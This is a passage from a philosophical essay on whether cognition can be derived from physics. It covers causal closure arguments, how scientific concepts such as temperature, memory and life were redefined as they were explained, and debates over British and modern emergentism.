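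The fifth step concerns undiscovered particles and forces. In quantum field theory, any particle that can interact with an electron can also be created by colliding an electron with its antiparticle. At CERN, physicists made such collisions and measured how quickly a particle called the Z boson decays, which depends on how many kinds of light particle it can decay into. The result corresponded to 2.9840 ± 0.0082 kinds of neutrino, and three are known. This leaves no room for another light particle that interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos themselves interact so weakly that, of the vast number that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one will hit anything in their body.

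Heavier particles could have escaped detection, but their total mass cannot exceed that of the dark matter in our part of the galaxy. For particles above 10¹¹ electron volts, this means at most about three per litre, or four in a human brain at any moment. Any new force would have to be weaker than gravity at distances of more than a tenth of a millimetre. At a thousandth of a millimetre, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but that would still be only 10⁻²⁷ of the strength of electromagnetism.

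Carroll says that knowing about particles does little to help with psychology or economics, and that it would be "ludicrous" to claim that we understand the theory of higher levels. He also says he has good reasons for his conclusion but not a proof.

Near the end he makes a more damaging admission, that the argument assumes the world is entirely physical. It would therefore beg the question against someone who believes in a non-physical mind, but it does make that belief harder to defend. The Core Theory has an equation for how the fields in a brain change from one moment to the next, so anyone who thinks such a mind intervenes has to say how the equation changes and what happens to conservation of energy.

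Carroll also lists ways in which he could be wrong. There might be a force that depends on how particles are arranged, so that they produce it in a brain but not in a cantaloupe. He concedes that current data do not rule out laws that take effect only in large, complicated collections of particles, because collider experiments study a few at a time. But he finds such laws very unlikely. In the Core Theory, what happens to a field at one point depends only on the fields at that point, so an electron behaves the same way in a rock and in a brain. (The cosmologist George Ellis, who argues that higher levels act downwards on lower ones, would disagree.)

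Particle physicists test the physical laws very precisely but on very simple systems, while physiologists study complicated living systems much less precisely, so each field partly makes up for the other's weakness. An influence that both had missed would have to appear only in highly organised matter and be too slight or too rare for physiologists to notice. That is possible, but there is no independent evidence for it, and I think most people would find the case that these laws are complete strong if their view of the mind did not depend on the answer.

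### From conservation laws to completeness

Gibb argues that even if Papineau is right that there is no mental energy, completeness follows only with two further assumptions. One is that nothing can redistribute the energy and momentum in a physical system without supplying some. The philosopher C. D. Broad seems to have rejected this, since he suggested that mental events prompt transfers of energy between physical things without contributing any. The other assumption is that a non-physical event could help determine a physical event only by changing the amount or distribution of energy and momentum.

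Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, describes a way that second assumption could be false. A man walks past a house just as the wind dislodges a slate, which kills him. His death is a coincidence because what brought him there had nothing to do with what loosened the slate. It would not be a coincidence if a jealous neighbour had set a tripwire. Lowe suggests that a bodily movement results from many separate chains of events in the brain, and that a mental event may make them converge. A scientist could identify every physical cause of the movement and still miss this. But an earlier event in the brain that set off all the chains would explain the convergence just as well, and Lowe offers no evidence that no such events occur.

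He has a better point about timing. If physiologists find a brain event that is sufficient for a movement and occurs 100 milliseconds before it, they may not yet have evidence of another sufficient physical cause 90 milliseconds before the movement, when a mental event produced by the first might be causing it. Papineau's word "immediate" excludes this possibility, so his premise claims more than the discovery of an earlier sufficient physical cause would show.

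Gibb's own proposal uses double prevention. For example, a barrier protects a vase from a thrown rock until somebody presses a button that destroys the barrier. Pressing the button gives the rock no energy, but the vase would not have broken if nobody had pressed it. In Gibb's example, Kate wants to keep still, and this desire would stop a neuron from making her arm rise. She also has a stronger desire to flick a hair from her eye, which prevents the first desire from interfering. The stronger desire affects what her arm does, but it acts only on another desire, not on anything physical.

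This is consistent with the conservation laws only because the desire to keep still never actually stops a neuron. Gibb accepts that energy would not be conserved if it did. She proposes that the brain activity leading to the movement also always produces the overriding desire, so Kate's neurons do exactly what physics predicts, and no experiment on them could show that the two desires were there. Tiehen uses a similar example, in which two invented substances cancel each other out, to show that the physical truths do not logically entail completeness unless one adds that nothing else exists. He suggests that physicalists might do better to argue from simplicity.

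None of this much weakens Papineau's evidence, which he never meant as a logical proof. Gibb and Lowe also leave part of the dependence claim intact. Gibb thinks that brain events cause mental ones, and Lowe allows that every mental event may ultimately have a sufficient physical cause. The physical facts could then still determine the facts about cognition, but with the help of laws that are not part of physics.

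### Which physics?

Hempel, who defined emergence relative to a theory, also asked which theory people mean when they say that everything is physical. Stoljar's *Hempel's Dilemma* quotes Hempel's example of eighteenth-century physics, which included a "caloric fluid" thought to be the substance of heat. Today's physics will change too, so if "physical" means whatever today's theories contain, the completeness of physics is probably false. If "physical" means whatever a final theory will contain, nobody knows what the claim means. It might even be trivial, because physicists could call anything physical once they needed it to explain the mind.

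Spurrett (1999), in *The Completeness of Physics*, offers another option. He counts as physical whatever is needed to fix the probabilities of effects that everyone already regards as physical, and hypothesizes that nothing chemical, biological or psychological will be needed. This hypothesis is not trivial, because it could be false, and we can understand it without knowing the final theory. Spurrett (2001), in *What Physical Properties Are*, argues more generally that what "physical" has to mean depends on the question.

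Carroll's work suggests a different answer, in which "physical" refers to the fields of the Core Theory. Newton's law of gravity came with no indication of where it would fail, which could have been at high speeds, in very weak gravity, or for antimatter. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, so it comes with an energy limit below which it should hold, and brains operate far below that limit. A deeper theory may replace the Core Theory, but it should give the same results for brains.

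Spurrett's answer requires us to know something about cognition, since we must be able to tell whether a basic law includes anything psychological. This is easy for mass and charge. It would be harder for a law about stored information, because people disagree about whether storing information is already a kind of cognition. Carroll's answer avoids this difficulty by naming the fields, but it depends more on current physics being right.

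### What the causal argument assumes about cognition

The first premise of the causal argument also assumes that cognition can move bodies. This partly characterises cognition, because it rules out anything without physical effects, but it does not help us tell thinking from digestion.

The premise is so minimal that the argument is very general but does not support the explanation claim. Papineau applies the same reasoning to a burrowing animal and to a hurricane. Someone could accept that hurricanes are physical because they knock down houses, yet have no idea why hurricanes form or rotate.

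The argument may also leave out part of what we mean by cognition. Papineau says that mathematical and moral facts arguably have no physical effects, and that the completeness of physics gives us no reason to think they are physical. When a woman adds 17 and 25 and writes down 42, something in her brain moves the pen, and the fact that 42 is the right answer presumably plays no part in moving it. If reasoning partly consists in meeting standards of correctness, the causal argument applies to the process in her brain but not obviously to the standards.

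### Simulation and the derivation claim

Completeness does not establish the derivation claim either. Spurrett says physics could be complete even without a general reduction of other sciences to it. Carroll believes that a many-to-one map connects physical states with mental ones, but he admits nobody can yet specify it. Someone who knew the state of the woman's brain and had unlimited powers of calculation could predict which buttons her finger would press. To deduce that she had remembered the number rather than guessed it, they would also need the map.

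The physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A simulation is perfect in his sense if no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish the computer from the system. If the system behaves randomly, the computer must produce the same results with the same probabilities. A person using an abacus and a chip running a flight simulator are very different, but both are physical systems that obey the same laws (Quanta Magazine, 2015).

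An ordinary digital computer could not perfectly simulate every finite physical system in a world that obeyed classical physics, because quantities there vary continuously and a finite input cannot describe every possible state. Deutsch designed a quantum computer that he argued could do so in our world. He regards the principle that such a computer is possible as empirical, like the conservation of energy. A well-tested theory that contradicted the principle would refute it, though no single experiment could.

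He applied this to the mind in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He argued that a computer, given enough time and memory, can emulate anything that physical objects do, so it must be possible to write a program that thinks.

The argument assumes that what brains do is a matter of physics, so it is not new evidence for the dependence claim. It does show that if physics is complete, a computer could in principle work out step by step what a brain will do, although undecidability results show that some questions about the long-run behaviour of systems have no computable answer. But Deutsch's definition compares a computer and a system only after someone has labelled their inputs and outputs. A simulation of the woman's brain could have labels for the positions of particles or for the digits she dials, but it would have a label for remembering only if someone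 had decided which states to call remembering. Whether the simulation would itself remember anything is a separate question.

Deutsch acknowledged that knowing such a program is possible does not tell anyone how to write it. In the 2012 essay, he said that no one was close to knowing how brains achieve their abilities, and that the field had made no progress because it lacked the right philosophy. That verdict is out of date, because engineers have since trained programs to do much of what he had in mind, mostly without settling what thinking is. They know the physics of the chips and can inspect every number in the programs, but people still disagree about whether the programs think.

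## The view that definition and explanation develop together

Few sciences began with a definition of what they study. Researchers usually start from examples that everyone accepts, look for what produces them, and revise their idea of the subject as they learn more. Some people expect the study of cognition to go the same way. They think a good definition will arrive at about the same time as a good explanation, and that the definition may not match what people mean by "cognition" today.

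### Reasons for putting off a definition

Francis Crick, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch took this approach to consciousness. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, Crick and Koch (1990) held that everyone has a rough idea of what the word means, and that a formal definition would be misleading or too narrow until people understood the problem much better. Kim's method begins by saying what something is for, but they declined to do this for consciousness because it seemed odd to worry about the function of something while being so vague about what it is.

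Crick and Koch chose to study visual awareness, because vision is fairly similar in people and monkeys and scientists already knew a good deal about it. They left aside self-consciousness, hypnosis and whether octopuses are conscious. They guessed that one mechanism, or a few, underlies every form of consciousness, so that explaining one form would largely explain the rest. They proposed that the neurons responding to a single object fire roughly in step, probably 40 to 70 times a second.

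Crick and Koch still needed a way to tell when awareness was present. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual part of the cortex can point fairly accurately at objects that they deny seeing. Crick and Koch wanted to know which brain pathways these people use, since those pathways might not be the ones involved in awareness. Blindsight can help separate the two only if we accept the denial as evidence that awareness is missing. The research therefore depended from the start on the assumption that people can usually report what they are aware of, which characterises awareness but is far from defining it.

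In *Interview with Christof Koch* (2008), Koch said that definitions come only with hindsight, and that it still isn't easy to say what a gene is.

### Theories that change each other

The philosopher Patricia Churchland gave this approach a general form in *Mind-brain reduction* (1982). She argued that reduction is a relation between theories, and that theories rarely stay the same long enough to fit the textbook account. Researchers at neighbouring levels use each other's results to correct their own work, which she calls co-evolution. The two theories they finally connect have developed from the ones they started with. On this account, nobody should expect future neuroscience to contain the current idea of memory.

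She also counts our everyday way of explaining people as a theory. We say that a bus driver stopped because he heard the bell, believed that a passenger wanted to get off, and wanted to let the passenger off. We learn to talk like this as children and hardly notice that it is a theory, but it could be wrong.

How much of an old theory survives varies a great deal. In *Intertheoretic Reduction* (1999), Patricia and Paul Churchland arrange cases from the history of science along a spectrum. Light survived its reduction, since physicists identified it with electromagnetic waves. Mass survived in an altered form. Newton treated it as a property of a body alone, whereas in special relativity it depends on the frame of reference. Phlogiston, which chemists once thought escaped from burning things, did not survive.

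Researchers can fail to explain something even if they may revise their definition of it as they go. The Churchlands' examples include two failed projects that nobody rescued by redefining what was to be explained. For about forty years physicists hoped to derive Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism from the mechanics of an aether filling all of space, until special relativity ended the attempt. Astronomers expected chemistry or mechanics to explain why stars shine, but chemical or mechanical energy would have lasted only tens of millions of years, and geologists had evidence that the Earth was billions of years old.

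In *Explanatory Pluralism And The Co-Evolution Of Theories In Science*, McCauley complains that "co-evolution" covers three different outcomes. Psychology might come to fit closely onto neuroscience, neuroscience might replace it, or the two might go on influencing each other while each keeps its own explanations. He finds replacement the least plausible and favours lasting coexistence. Hochstein (2015), in *Giving up on convergence and autonomy*, likewise describes theories in the two fields as codependent but irreconcilable. Only a close fit would do much for the derivation claim, though the dependence claim could be true in all three cases. Co-evolution describes how researchers proceed, so accepting it does not commit anyone to a particular outcome.

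### Redescribing what needs explaining

Finding a mechanism often changes people's view of what the mechanism does. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), William Bechtel and Robert Richardson call this reconstituting the phenomena. One of their examples is the Mendelian trait, which first meant a visible feature of an organism and later an enzyme that a single gene produces.

The concept of memory changed in a similar way. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards, Molaison could not form lasting memories of events. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved from day to day, although each time he did not remember having done it before. Psychologists now treat memory for events and memory for skills as different things with different mechanisms, a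 distinction they drew from evidence like this rather than from analysing the word "memory".

How we describe what we want to explain also limits which explanations are acceptable. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain*, points out that two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply, but most people don't multiply that way. The sticks fit a description that covers only people's right answers, but not one that also covers how long people take and which mistakes they make. A more detailed description rules out more models, so researchers benefit from improving it even while they are looking for the mechanism.

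Craver's main case is the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the electrical pulse in a squid's nerve fibre. They built the equations partly from laws of physics and chemistry, and other scientists could use them to derive electrical features of nerve cells in many species. Yet Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the pulse, because they did not know how the cell's membrane changes to let ions through, which others discovered later. A derivation can therefore come well before the explanation, even when the target is measurable with a voltmeter.

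Craver also warns about "filler terms" such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which often stand for an activity that nobody has identified. They are harmless as long as people remember that they are placeholders. Neisser's description of cognition consists largely of such words, including "transform" and "store". Researchers can use it to decide where to look, but a theory that merely repeated it would explain nothing.

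### How temperature became measurable

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every thermometer maker used his own standard. To mark a scale, a maker needs fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. People proposed melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory, and the hottest water a still hand could bear. The philosopher Hasok Chang asked how anyone could know that such a point was fixed without already having a reliable thermometer. NYU's course notes on his book *Inventing Temperature* set out his answer in stages.

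People first judged temperature by touch, which is good enough to tell a fire from snow. They then built thermoscopes, unnumbered tubes in which a fluid rises as it warms. They had reason to trust a thermoscope because it matched touch in clear cases, but they could also use it to correct touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into lukewarm water, the water will feel cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The thermoscope shows a single temperature, and we trust it over our hands.

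Chang calls the rule behind this the principle of respect. A new standard must agree with the old one well enough to count as its successor, though it may overrule the old one in particular cases. With thermoscopes, people could look for events that always gave the same reading, then use two such events to mark degrees. Chang, who discussed the idea on The HPS Podcast, calls this process epistemic iteration. People begin from an imperfect position and use what they find to correct it.

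Boiling water turned out to be a poor fixed point for thermometers. A committee that the Royal Society of London formed in 1776 recommended a standard air pressure, but the boiling point also varied for other reasons. Jean-André De Luc suspected that air dissolved in the water made it boil at too low a temperature, so he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. His purified water boiled at 112.2°C. Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 100.000°C in a metal vessel and at 101.232°C in a glass one. In 1869 Georg Krebs reported heating water to 200°C before it boiled.

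Scientists avoided this problem by measuring the temperature of the steam instead, which stayed much closer to 100°C. Then, in 1880 and 1881, John Aitken found that steam could cool below that point without condensing if the air contained no dust. The fixed points had worked because ordinary water contains air and ordinary air contains dust, neither of which was known to the people who first relied on them.

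They also had to decide how to measure temperatures between the fixed points, since mercury, alcohol and air expand in different ways as they warm. De Luc tested mercury by mixing ice-cold and boiling water in known proportions. His scale had 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water, so equal parts should have given 40, but mercury showed 38.6, according to the NYU notes. His test assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree, which nobody could check without a thermometer they already trusted.

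All this time, people disagreed about what temperature was. The NYU notes list some of the proposals. In 1804 Count Rumford thought temperature was how often molecules vibrate about fixed positions, and that there was no lowest temperature. John Herapath proposed in 1820 that it was proportional to the speed of the molecules, and John Waterston in 1843 that it was proportional to *mv*², their mass times the square of their speed.

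People could use the gas laws to choose between Herapath's and Waterston's definitions of temperature. In the derivation given earlier, pressure times volume is proportional to *mv*². If temperature were proportional to *v*, as Herapath proposed, doubling the temperature would quadruple the pressure of a gas in a closed box. But on the scale scientists already used, which starts at absolute zero, doubling the temperature only doubles the pressure. Waterston's definition fitted that scale, while Herapath could keep his only by replacing it.

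The kinetic theory then changed the concept. Temperature acquired a lowest possible value. It also became an average over many molecules, so that it makes no sense to ask for the temperature of one of them, and nobody could have learned either fact by touching things. Even so, hot things were still hot. (The fit is not perfect even in this favourite example. Churchland notes that entropy, a single quantity in the older theory of heat, has no single counterpart in the newer one.)

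### How biologists explained living things without defining life

Belief in vital forces faded as scientists explained one process after another. People often say that Friedrich Wöhler refuted vitalism in 1828 when he made urea, a substance found in urine, from a compound that did not come from a living thing. But Mariscal points out in *Life* that many chemists already believed living things worked mechanically, and that other researchers went on developing vitalist theories well into the twentieth century.

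Fermentation was one of these processes. Louis Pasteur held that only living yeast could turn sugar into alcohol. In 1897 Eduard Buchner ground up yeast cells, pressed out the juice and found that the juice fermented sugar too. Biochemists then identified the enzymes involved and worked out the sequence of reactions, and they did the same for much of the rest of metabolism.

Heredity took longer to explain. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty took DNA from bacteria with a smooth outer coat and added it to a strain that had none. Some of the second strain grew smooth coats, and so did their descendants. The double helix followed in 1953, and Crick and Koch (2003) recall that it immediately suggested what genes are made of, how cells copy them and how they act. None of these scientists needed to define life, because they could measure alcohol and see which colonies were smooth.

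Meanwhile, definitions of life multiplied, and Mariscal thinks there may be thousands, with no sign of agreement. Cleland and Chyba (2002) explain in *Defining 'Life'* why each one has problems. Metabolic definitions tend to count fire as alive, and thermodynamic ones tend to count crystals. A popular definition, "a self-sustained chemical system capable of undergoing Darwinian evolution", excludes mules because they are sterile. Cleland and Chyba expect the disagreement to last until there is a general theory of living systems, much as nobody could say what water was before there was a theory of molecules. They add that such a theory may never come, because life might not be a natural kind, a category that exists independently of how we classify things. In that case, its definition would always be a matter of choice.

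The lack of a theory of life has caused practical problems. In 1976 the two Viking landers tested Martian soil for microbes. The head of the biology team later wrote that one experiment's results, taken alone, would almost certainly have counted as evidence of life. But another instrument detected no organic molecules, and most scientists attributed the results to unusual chemistry in the soil. Cleland and Chyba report that this instrument could have missed about a million bacterial cells per gram of soil. Scientists studying yeast never had to decide which signs of life to trust, because they already knew that yeast was alive.

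In *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life*, the philosopher Edouard Machery (2012) argues that people should stop trying to define life. He argues that the everyday concept has no definition, because psychologists have found that people don't use definitions to sort things into everyday categories. A scientific concept could have one, but different sciences need different definitions. Researchers studying the origin of life want one broad enough to cover very simple systems. Astrobiologists have little use for one that requires evolution, since a lander can't wait long enough to observe it. Each field may settle on its own definition, and there is no neutral science from which to choose among them.

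If he is right, definition and explanation did not develop together in this case, since biologists showed that metabolism and heredity are chemical processes without arriving at a single definition of life. Arguments about whether viruses are alive did not cast doubt on this finding, because viruses consist of the same kinds of molecules as cells.

### What cognition has to start with

There are agreed cases of cognition, such as recalling a telephone number, and researchers have good measures of particular abilities. In a standard test of spatial memory, researchers time how long a mouse swims around a pool before finding a platform hidden just under the surface. Neuroscientists connect the mouse's performance to maps of space in the hippocampus, those maps to long-term potentiation (a lasting strengthening of the connections between neurons), and long-term potentiation to particular receptor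 molecules. In *Explaining the Brain*, Craver uses long-term potentiation, a proposed explanation of several kinds of memory, to ask what makes a good explanation in neuroscience.

However, no single instrument orders cognition as a whole the way a thermoscope orders temperature. A thermoscope can rank snow, soup and a feverish child from coldest to hottest, and its ranking mostly agrees with what we feel. Even tests of memory can disagree with each other, as when Molaison did terribly on one kind and learned normally on another. In this respect cognition is more like life than temperature, a comparison the philosopher Colin Allen has also made. Researchers could therefore explain particular abilities one at a time, as Kim's method allows, and define "cognition" later or never.

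But biologists had an advantage. Sugar and alcohol are chemical substances, so what Buchner wanted to explain was already part of chemistry, and his successors needed no bridge principle to reach it. Explaining remembering does require a bridge principle, and researchers must take some care even to tell when it has happened. A mouse that swims straight to the platform may remember where it is, or may have learned to follow some cue without knowing the place. To distinguish these, researchers can start the mouse from a new position, or remove the platform and see where it searches. Each control makes their characterisation of spatial memory a little more exact, and they need some of these improvements before they can tell what the molecules explain.

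### Changing the subject

If scientists eventually derived from physics how networks of neurons store and use information, they might announce that this is cognition. A critic could object that they had revised the meaning of "cognition" until it fitted something they could explain, and hadn't answered the original question about thinking.

Machery considers the same charge against scientific definitions of life and rejects it, even though he thinks the definitions are pointless for other reasons. He argues that any serious definition will count dogs, birds and plants as alive, and rocks and cars as not alive, and that scientists would have reached it by asking what the familiar examples have in common. Some disagreement about borderline cases therefore does not make it a definition of a different subject. Cleland (2022), in *Why the term 'life' is important to research in astrobiology*,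 makes a similar point about alchemists and modern chemists, who explained the same familiar substance, water, in different ways. Chang's principle of respect has the same effect for temperature. If an instrument ranked snow as hotter than boiling water, we would say it was measuring something else.

The reply works well as long as most of the examples turn out to be real and of the same kind, but sometimes they don't. Jade is actually two different minerals. People once believed that on any clear night they could see the inside of a great sphere enclosing the earth, but no such sphere existed.

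Phlogiston is a more instructive example. When chemists gave it up, they still had to explain burning, because phlogiston was only part of an explanation of it. To apply this to the mind, we have to decide which of our words name the things we want explained. The Churchlands suggest that beliefs, like phlogiston, may turn out not to exist. Even if beliefs don't exist, scientists will still have to explain why the bus driver stops when the bell rings and drives on when it doesn't, and that is recognisably a question about cognition. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* argues that a failed reduction would be no reason to drop everyday psychology, including beliefs, any more than it was a reason to drop classical genetics.

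The harder problem is that several revised concepts can cover the same clear examples. Two theories of memory might explain equally well how people remember telephone numbers, while only one of them implies that a bacterium remembers when it keeps a chemical trace of recent conditions. Both would still be theories of memory, and the clear cases would give us no reason to prefer either. Scientists might then agree they had shown that human memory follows from physical laws, but still disagree about whether what they had explained in the bacterium was memory.

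## The view that mind follows laws of its own

Emergentists think that a person who knew all the laws of physics and the position of every particle in a brain, but had never met anything that thinks, could not work out that the brain was thinking. Most of them accept that the brain is made of ordinary matter, and that another brain in the same physical state and surroundings would think the same thoughts. But they deny that the laws connecting physical states with thoughts follow from the laws of physics. They therefore accept a version of the dependence claim and reject the derivation claim.

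### Mill's distinction and Broad's laws

John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), distinguished two ways in which causes can act together. If two people push a cart, we can find the effect by adding their pushes, taking direction into account. Mill called this the composition of causes and thought it held throughout mechanics, but chemistry seemed different. Elly Vintiadis's *Emergence*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of zinc and hydrochloric acid, which react to form hydrogen and zinc chloride, and the zinc chloride has properties that neither original substance has. Mill thought life and mind also had laws of this second kind, which he called heteropathic. In 1875 George Henry Lewes called their effects "emergent".

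Non-additivity, where a combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects, turned out to be a poor sign that something does not follow from the lower level. When two gliders collide in the Game of Life, the result is very different from the sum of what each would have done alone, but it still follows from the game's rules. Wilson describes how systems like this led to non-additivity being treated as a mark of weak emergence instead of strong emergence.

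The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), had a better test. He pointed out that even when effects simply add up, we learn this from experience. If we know how much water each of two taps delivers alone, we still can't deduce how much they deliver together, because they may share a pipe and slow each other down. To predict what a whole will do, we need to know how its parts behave separately and the law by which those behaviours combine. In mechanics, one law of combination works for everything, so someone who has never seen a clock can predict how it will run from a description of its springs and wheels.

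Chemists in 1925 had no general law for deducing a compound's properties from those of its elements. They could learn the properties of silver chloride only by examining it, not by studying silver, chlorine or their other compounds. Yet every sample behaved the same way, so Broad had no doubt that the ingredients and their arrangement completely determined the compound's properties.

He thought the world might consist of several orders, such as elements, compounds and living bodies, each made of things from the order below. Under a trans-ordinal law, things with certain parts in a certain arrangement have a property that does not follow from how those parts behave anywhere else. People can discover such a law only after observing an example, but they can then use it to make predictions like any other law. The power to reproduce might be a property of this kind, whereas much of how the heart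 beats might follow from physics, chemistry and the structure of the body.

Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see atoms as easily as we see haystacks, to show that he did not just mean that the calculations were hard. If chemistry is not emergent, the archangel can deduce that nitrogen and hydrogen form a gas that dissolves readily in water. He can also predict what this gas, ammonia, will do to the lining of a nose and the nerves behind it. But he can't deduce what it smells like unless he has smelled it or somebody has told him. Broad concluded that the laws connecting matter with smells and colours must be emergent, even if the laws of chemistry were not. He was more cautious about movement and behaviour, where an apparently emergent law might always reflect our ignorance of microscopic structure or our weakness at mathematics.

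### What happened to the chemical examples

In 1927, two years after Broad's book, Walter Heitler and Fritz London applied quantum mechanics to a pair of hydrogen atoms. Schrödinger's equation, then a year old, needs to know the energy of the particles. Apart from the energy of their motion, this is

*V* = Σ *qᵢqⱼ* / 4πε₀*rᵢⱼ*,

where *qᵢ* and *qⱼ* are the charges of two particles, *rᵢⱼ* is the distance between them, ε₀ is a constant, and the sum covers every pair. The same rule applies to one atom, two atoms or a crystal. It is the kind of general law of combination that Broad had said chemists lacked.

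Heitler and London found that if the two electrons have opposite spins, the energy is lowest when the atoms are close together, so they bond. If the spins are the same, the atoms repel each other. The theory also explains why a third hydrogen atom does not join the pair. Their method gives only about two-thirds of the bond's measured strength, but by 1933 Hubert James and Albert Coolidge had calculated the strength to within about one per cent.

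The philosopher Brian McLaughlin argued in 1992 that British emergentism ended because quantum mechanics, and the science that followed from it, showed it to be wrong. In his view the doctrine was a reasonable guess about nature and contained no philosophical mistake. Hilbert and Sartenaer (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism*, dispute this history. They found no text from the period that treats quantum mechanics as a serious threat to emergentism, and several that treat the two as allies. Niels Bohr himself said in 1933 that biologists must take the existence of life as a starting point that nobody can explain. Hilbert and Sartenaer attribute the decline to philosophers' objections that a thing could not both depend on its parts and be independent of them, and that emergentists gave no reason to believe in emergence. Their 2026 paper, *Once Upon a Time in Emergentism*,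 also questions whether present-day emergentists believe what the early ones did.

They may be right about why people lost interest, but Broad's best examples still failed. Philosophers still argue about whether molecular structure is emergent. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, and dimethyl ether, a gas, are both made of two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, points out that the quantum-mechanical expression for the energy is therefore the same for both, so nobody can strictly derive the structure of either molecule from it. This doesn't save Broad's version of emergence, because he assumed the archangel knew how the atoms were arranged and asked only whether the other properties followed.

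The linguist Noam Chomsky draws a different lesson from the same events. He prefers to say that chemistry was unified with physics, not reduced to it, because physics had to change first. By 1900 chemists had worked out the relative weights of atoms, how many bonds each kind of atom usually forms, and the structures of many molecules. The physics of the time could not explain this. Quantum theory then transformed physics, and the new physics could be unified with a largely unchanged chemistry. An emergentist who said in 1900 that chemical bonding did not follow from the known laws of physics would have been right.

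Chomsky thinks that people who study language and the mind should likewise develop their own theories, and that brain science, rather than those theories, may have to change before anyone can connect the two. He uses "mental" the way people use "chemical", as a rough label that needs no definition. But even without a definition of "chemical", chemists could say exactly what they wanted physicists to explain, such as why a carbon atom usually forms four bonds. Physics in 1900 also couldn't explain some of its own experimental results, most famously those on the light that hot objects give off, and physicists have found no comparable failure in brains.

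### Modern versions

David Chalmers thinks conscious experience is the one clear case of strong emergence, and his view is close to Broad's about the smell of ammonia. Vintiadis notes that Chalmers does not require strongly emergent things to affect matter. Chalmers offers little support for separate laws of cognition, because he expects scientists to explain memory, attention and learning in the usual way, by finding mechanisms that perform those functions.

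The cosmologist George Ellis thinks emergence is much more common. He argues that higher levels set the context in which physical laws act, and he often uses a digital computer as his example. In a transistor, the voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between two others. Electrons obey the same laws whether the computer is sorting names or playing music, but the voltages differ because the program determines which transistors switch on and when. An equation for the electrons in one transistor has to include this changing voltage, which can't be predicted from that transistor alone. Ellis makes the same argument about the brain, where proteins in nerve cell membranes open and close as the voltage across the membrane changes. He concludes that physics at the lower level is not causally closed.

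However, a running program is also a pattern of electric charges. If the physical description includes that pattern, the keyboard and the person typing, it will include a physical cause for each voltage. The completeness of physics concerns the whole physical world, so a gap in the account of one transistor is not evidence against it. Ellis answers that a program is abstract, since the same one can run on very different machines. But locks can also be made of many materials, and they do nothing that physics forbids. Ellis also argues that quantum randomness prevented the early universe from determining what people would later write or paint, but Papineau's version of completeness allows for chance. Ellis does show that we often need the higher level to explain what a computer is doing, which is compatible with the dependence claim.

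Jessica Wilson defines weak and strong emergence in terms of a feature's powers, meaning what it can cause. Suppose a man's thirst depends on a state of his brain, and he reaches for a glass of water. If his thirst is strongly emergent, it has at least one power that the brain state lacks, and physics is not complete. If it is weakly emergent, it has only some of the brain state's powers and no others. The brain state might, for instance, also produce a pattern on a scanner that has nothing to do with being thirsty. The thirst and the brain state can then both cause the reaching without competing, because they share the power that produces it. Wilson still counts the thirst as distinct, since the man would have reached for the glass even if a slightly different brain state had made him thirsty.

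She prefers this test to asking what we can deduce, because we may be unable to deduce how an artificial system will behave even when it clearly has no new powers. By her test, weak emergence is common. She is not persuaded by the existing arguments that consciousness is strongly emergent. But she thinks there is good reason to believe in strongly emergent free will, because we experience ourselves making choices and nobody has given a good reason to distrust that experience.

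In 2024 the journal *Argumenta* published several responses to Wilson's book, along with her replies. To avoid competing causes without appealing to shared powers, Karen Bennett suggested that two causes each produce the whole of an effect only if each would still have produced it without the other. If the brain state guarantees thirst in every possible world, it could never occur without the thirst, so her condition is not met. Wilson (2024), in *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence*, objects with a case in which Billy and Suzy agree that each will throw a ball at a window only if the other does. Neither would have thrown alone, but either ball is enough to break the window. This may not be a counterexample, because Bennett's condition concerns what would happen if one of them did throw alone, and the window would still break.

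McLaughlin (2024), in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*, found a more important difficulty. The brain state might be connected to the thirst by a basic law of nature that does not follow from physics. The thirst would have no new powers, so it would be only weakly emergent, even though there would be a fundamental law about minds. Wilson agrees that she may have to amend her definition to require that any such law holds because of physical laws. Somebody would then have to show why the law holds. McLaughlin mentions that one could do this by treating a mental state as the state of having something inside that plays a certain causal role. This is the same as Kim's first step, which begins with a characterisation of the mental state.

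### Whether physics would have to fail in brains

If a strongly emergent decision moves a hand, some particles in the brain do not move as known physics predicts. McLaughlin interprets some British emergentists as believing in configurational forces, which particles exert only in complex arrangements. In the energy formula above, such a force would be an extra term that is zero for a few particles but not for a brain. McLaughlin accepts that Schrödinger's equation allows this, because one can put any kind of energy into it.

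McLaughlin's objection relies on a rule of quantum field theory, also used by Carroll, that fields affect each other only at the same point. A force that depended directly on the arrangement of a whole brain would break this rule, and McLaughlin thinks it would also conflict with relativity. Drawing on Carroll's work, he argues that the evidence for quantum field theory easily outweighs any intuition we have about a force of will.

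Wilson replies that the rule is less secure than it appears in textbooks. Physicists have to average a field over a small region to make mathematical sense of it, and they have studied theories with nonlocal interactions since the 1940s. But they do much of this work to remove the infinities that arise at extremely short distances. An interaction spread over a region far smaller than an atom would do little to make a brain-wide interaction more plausible.

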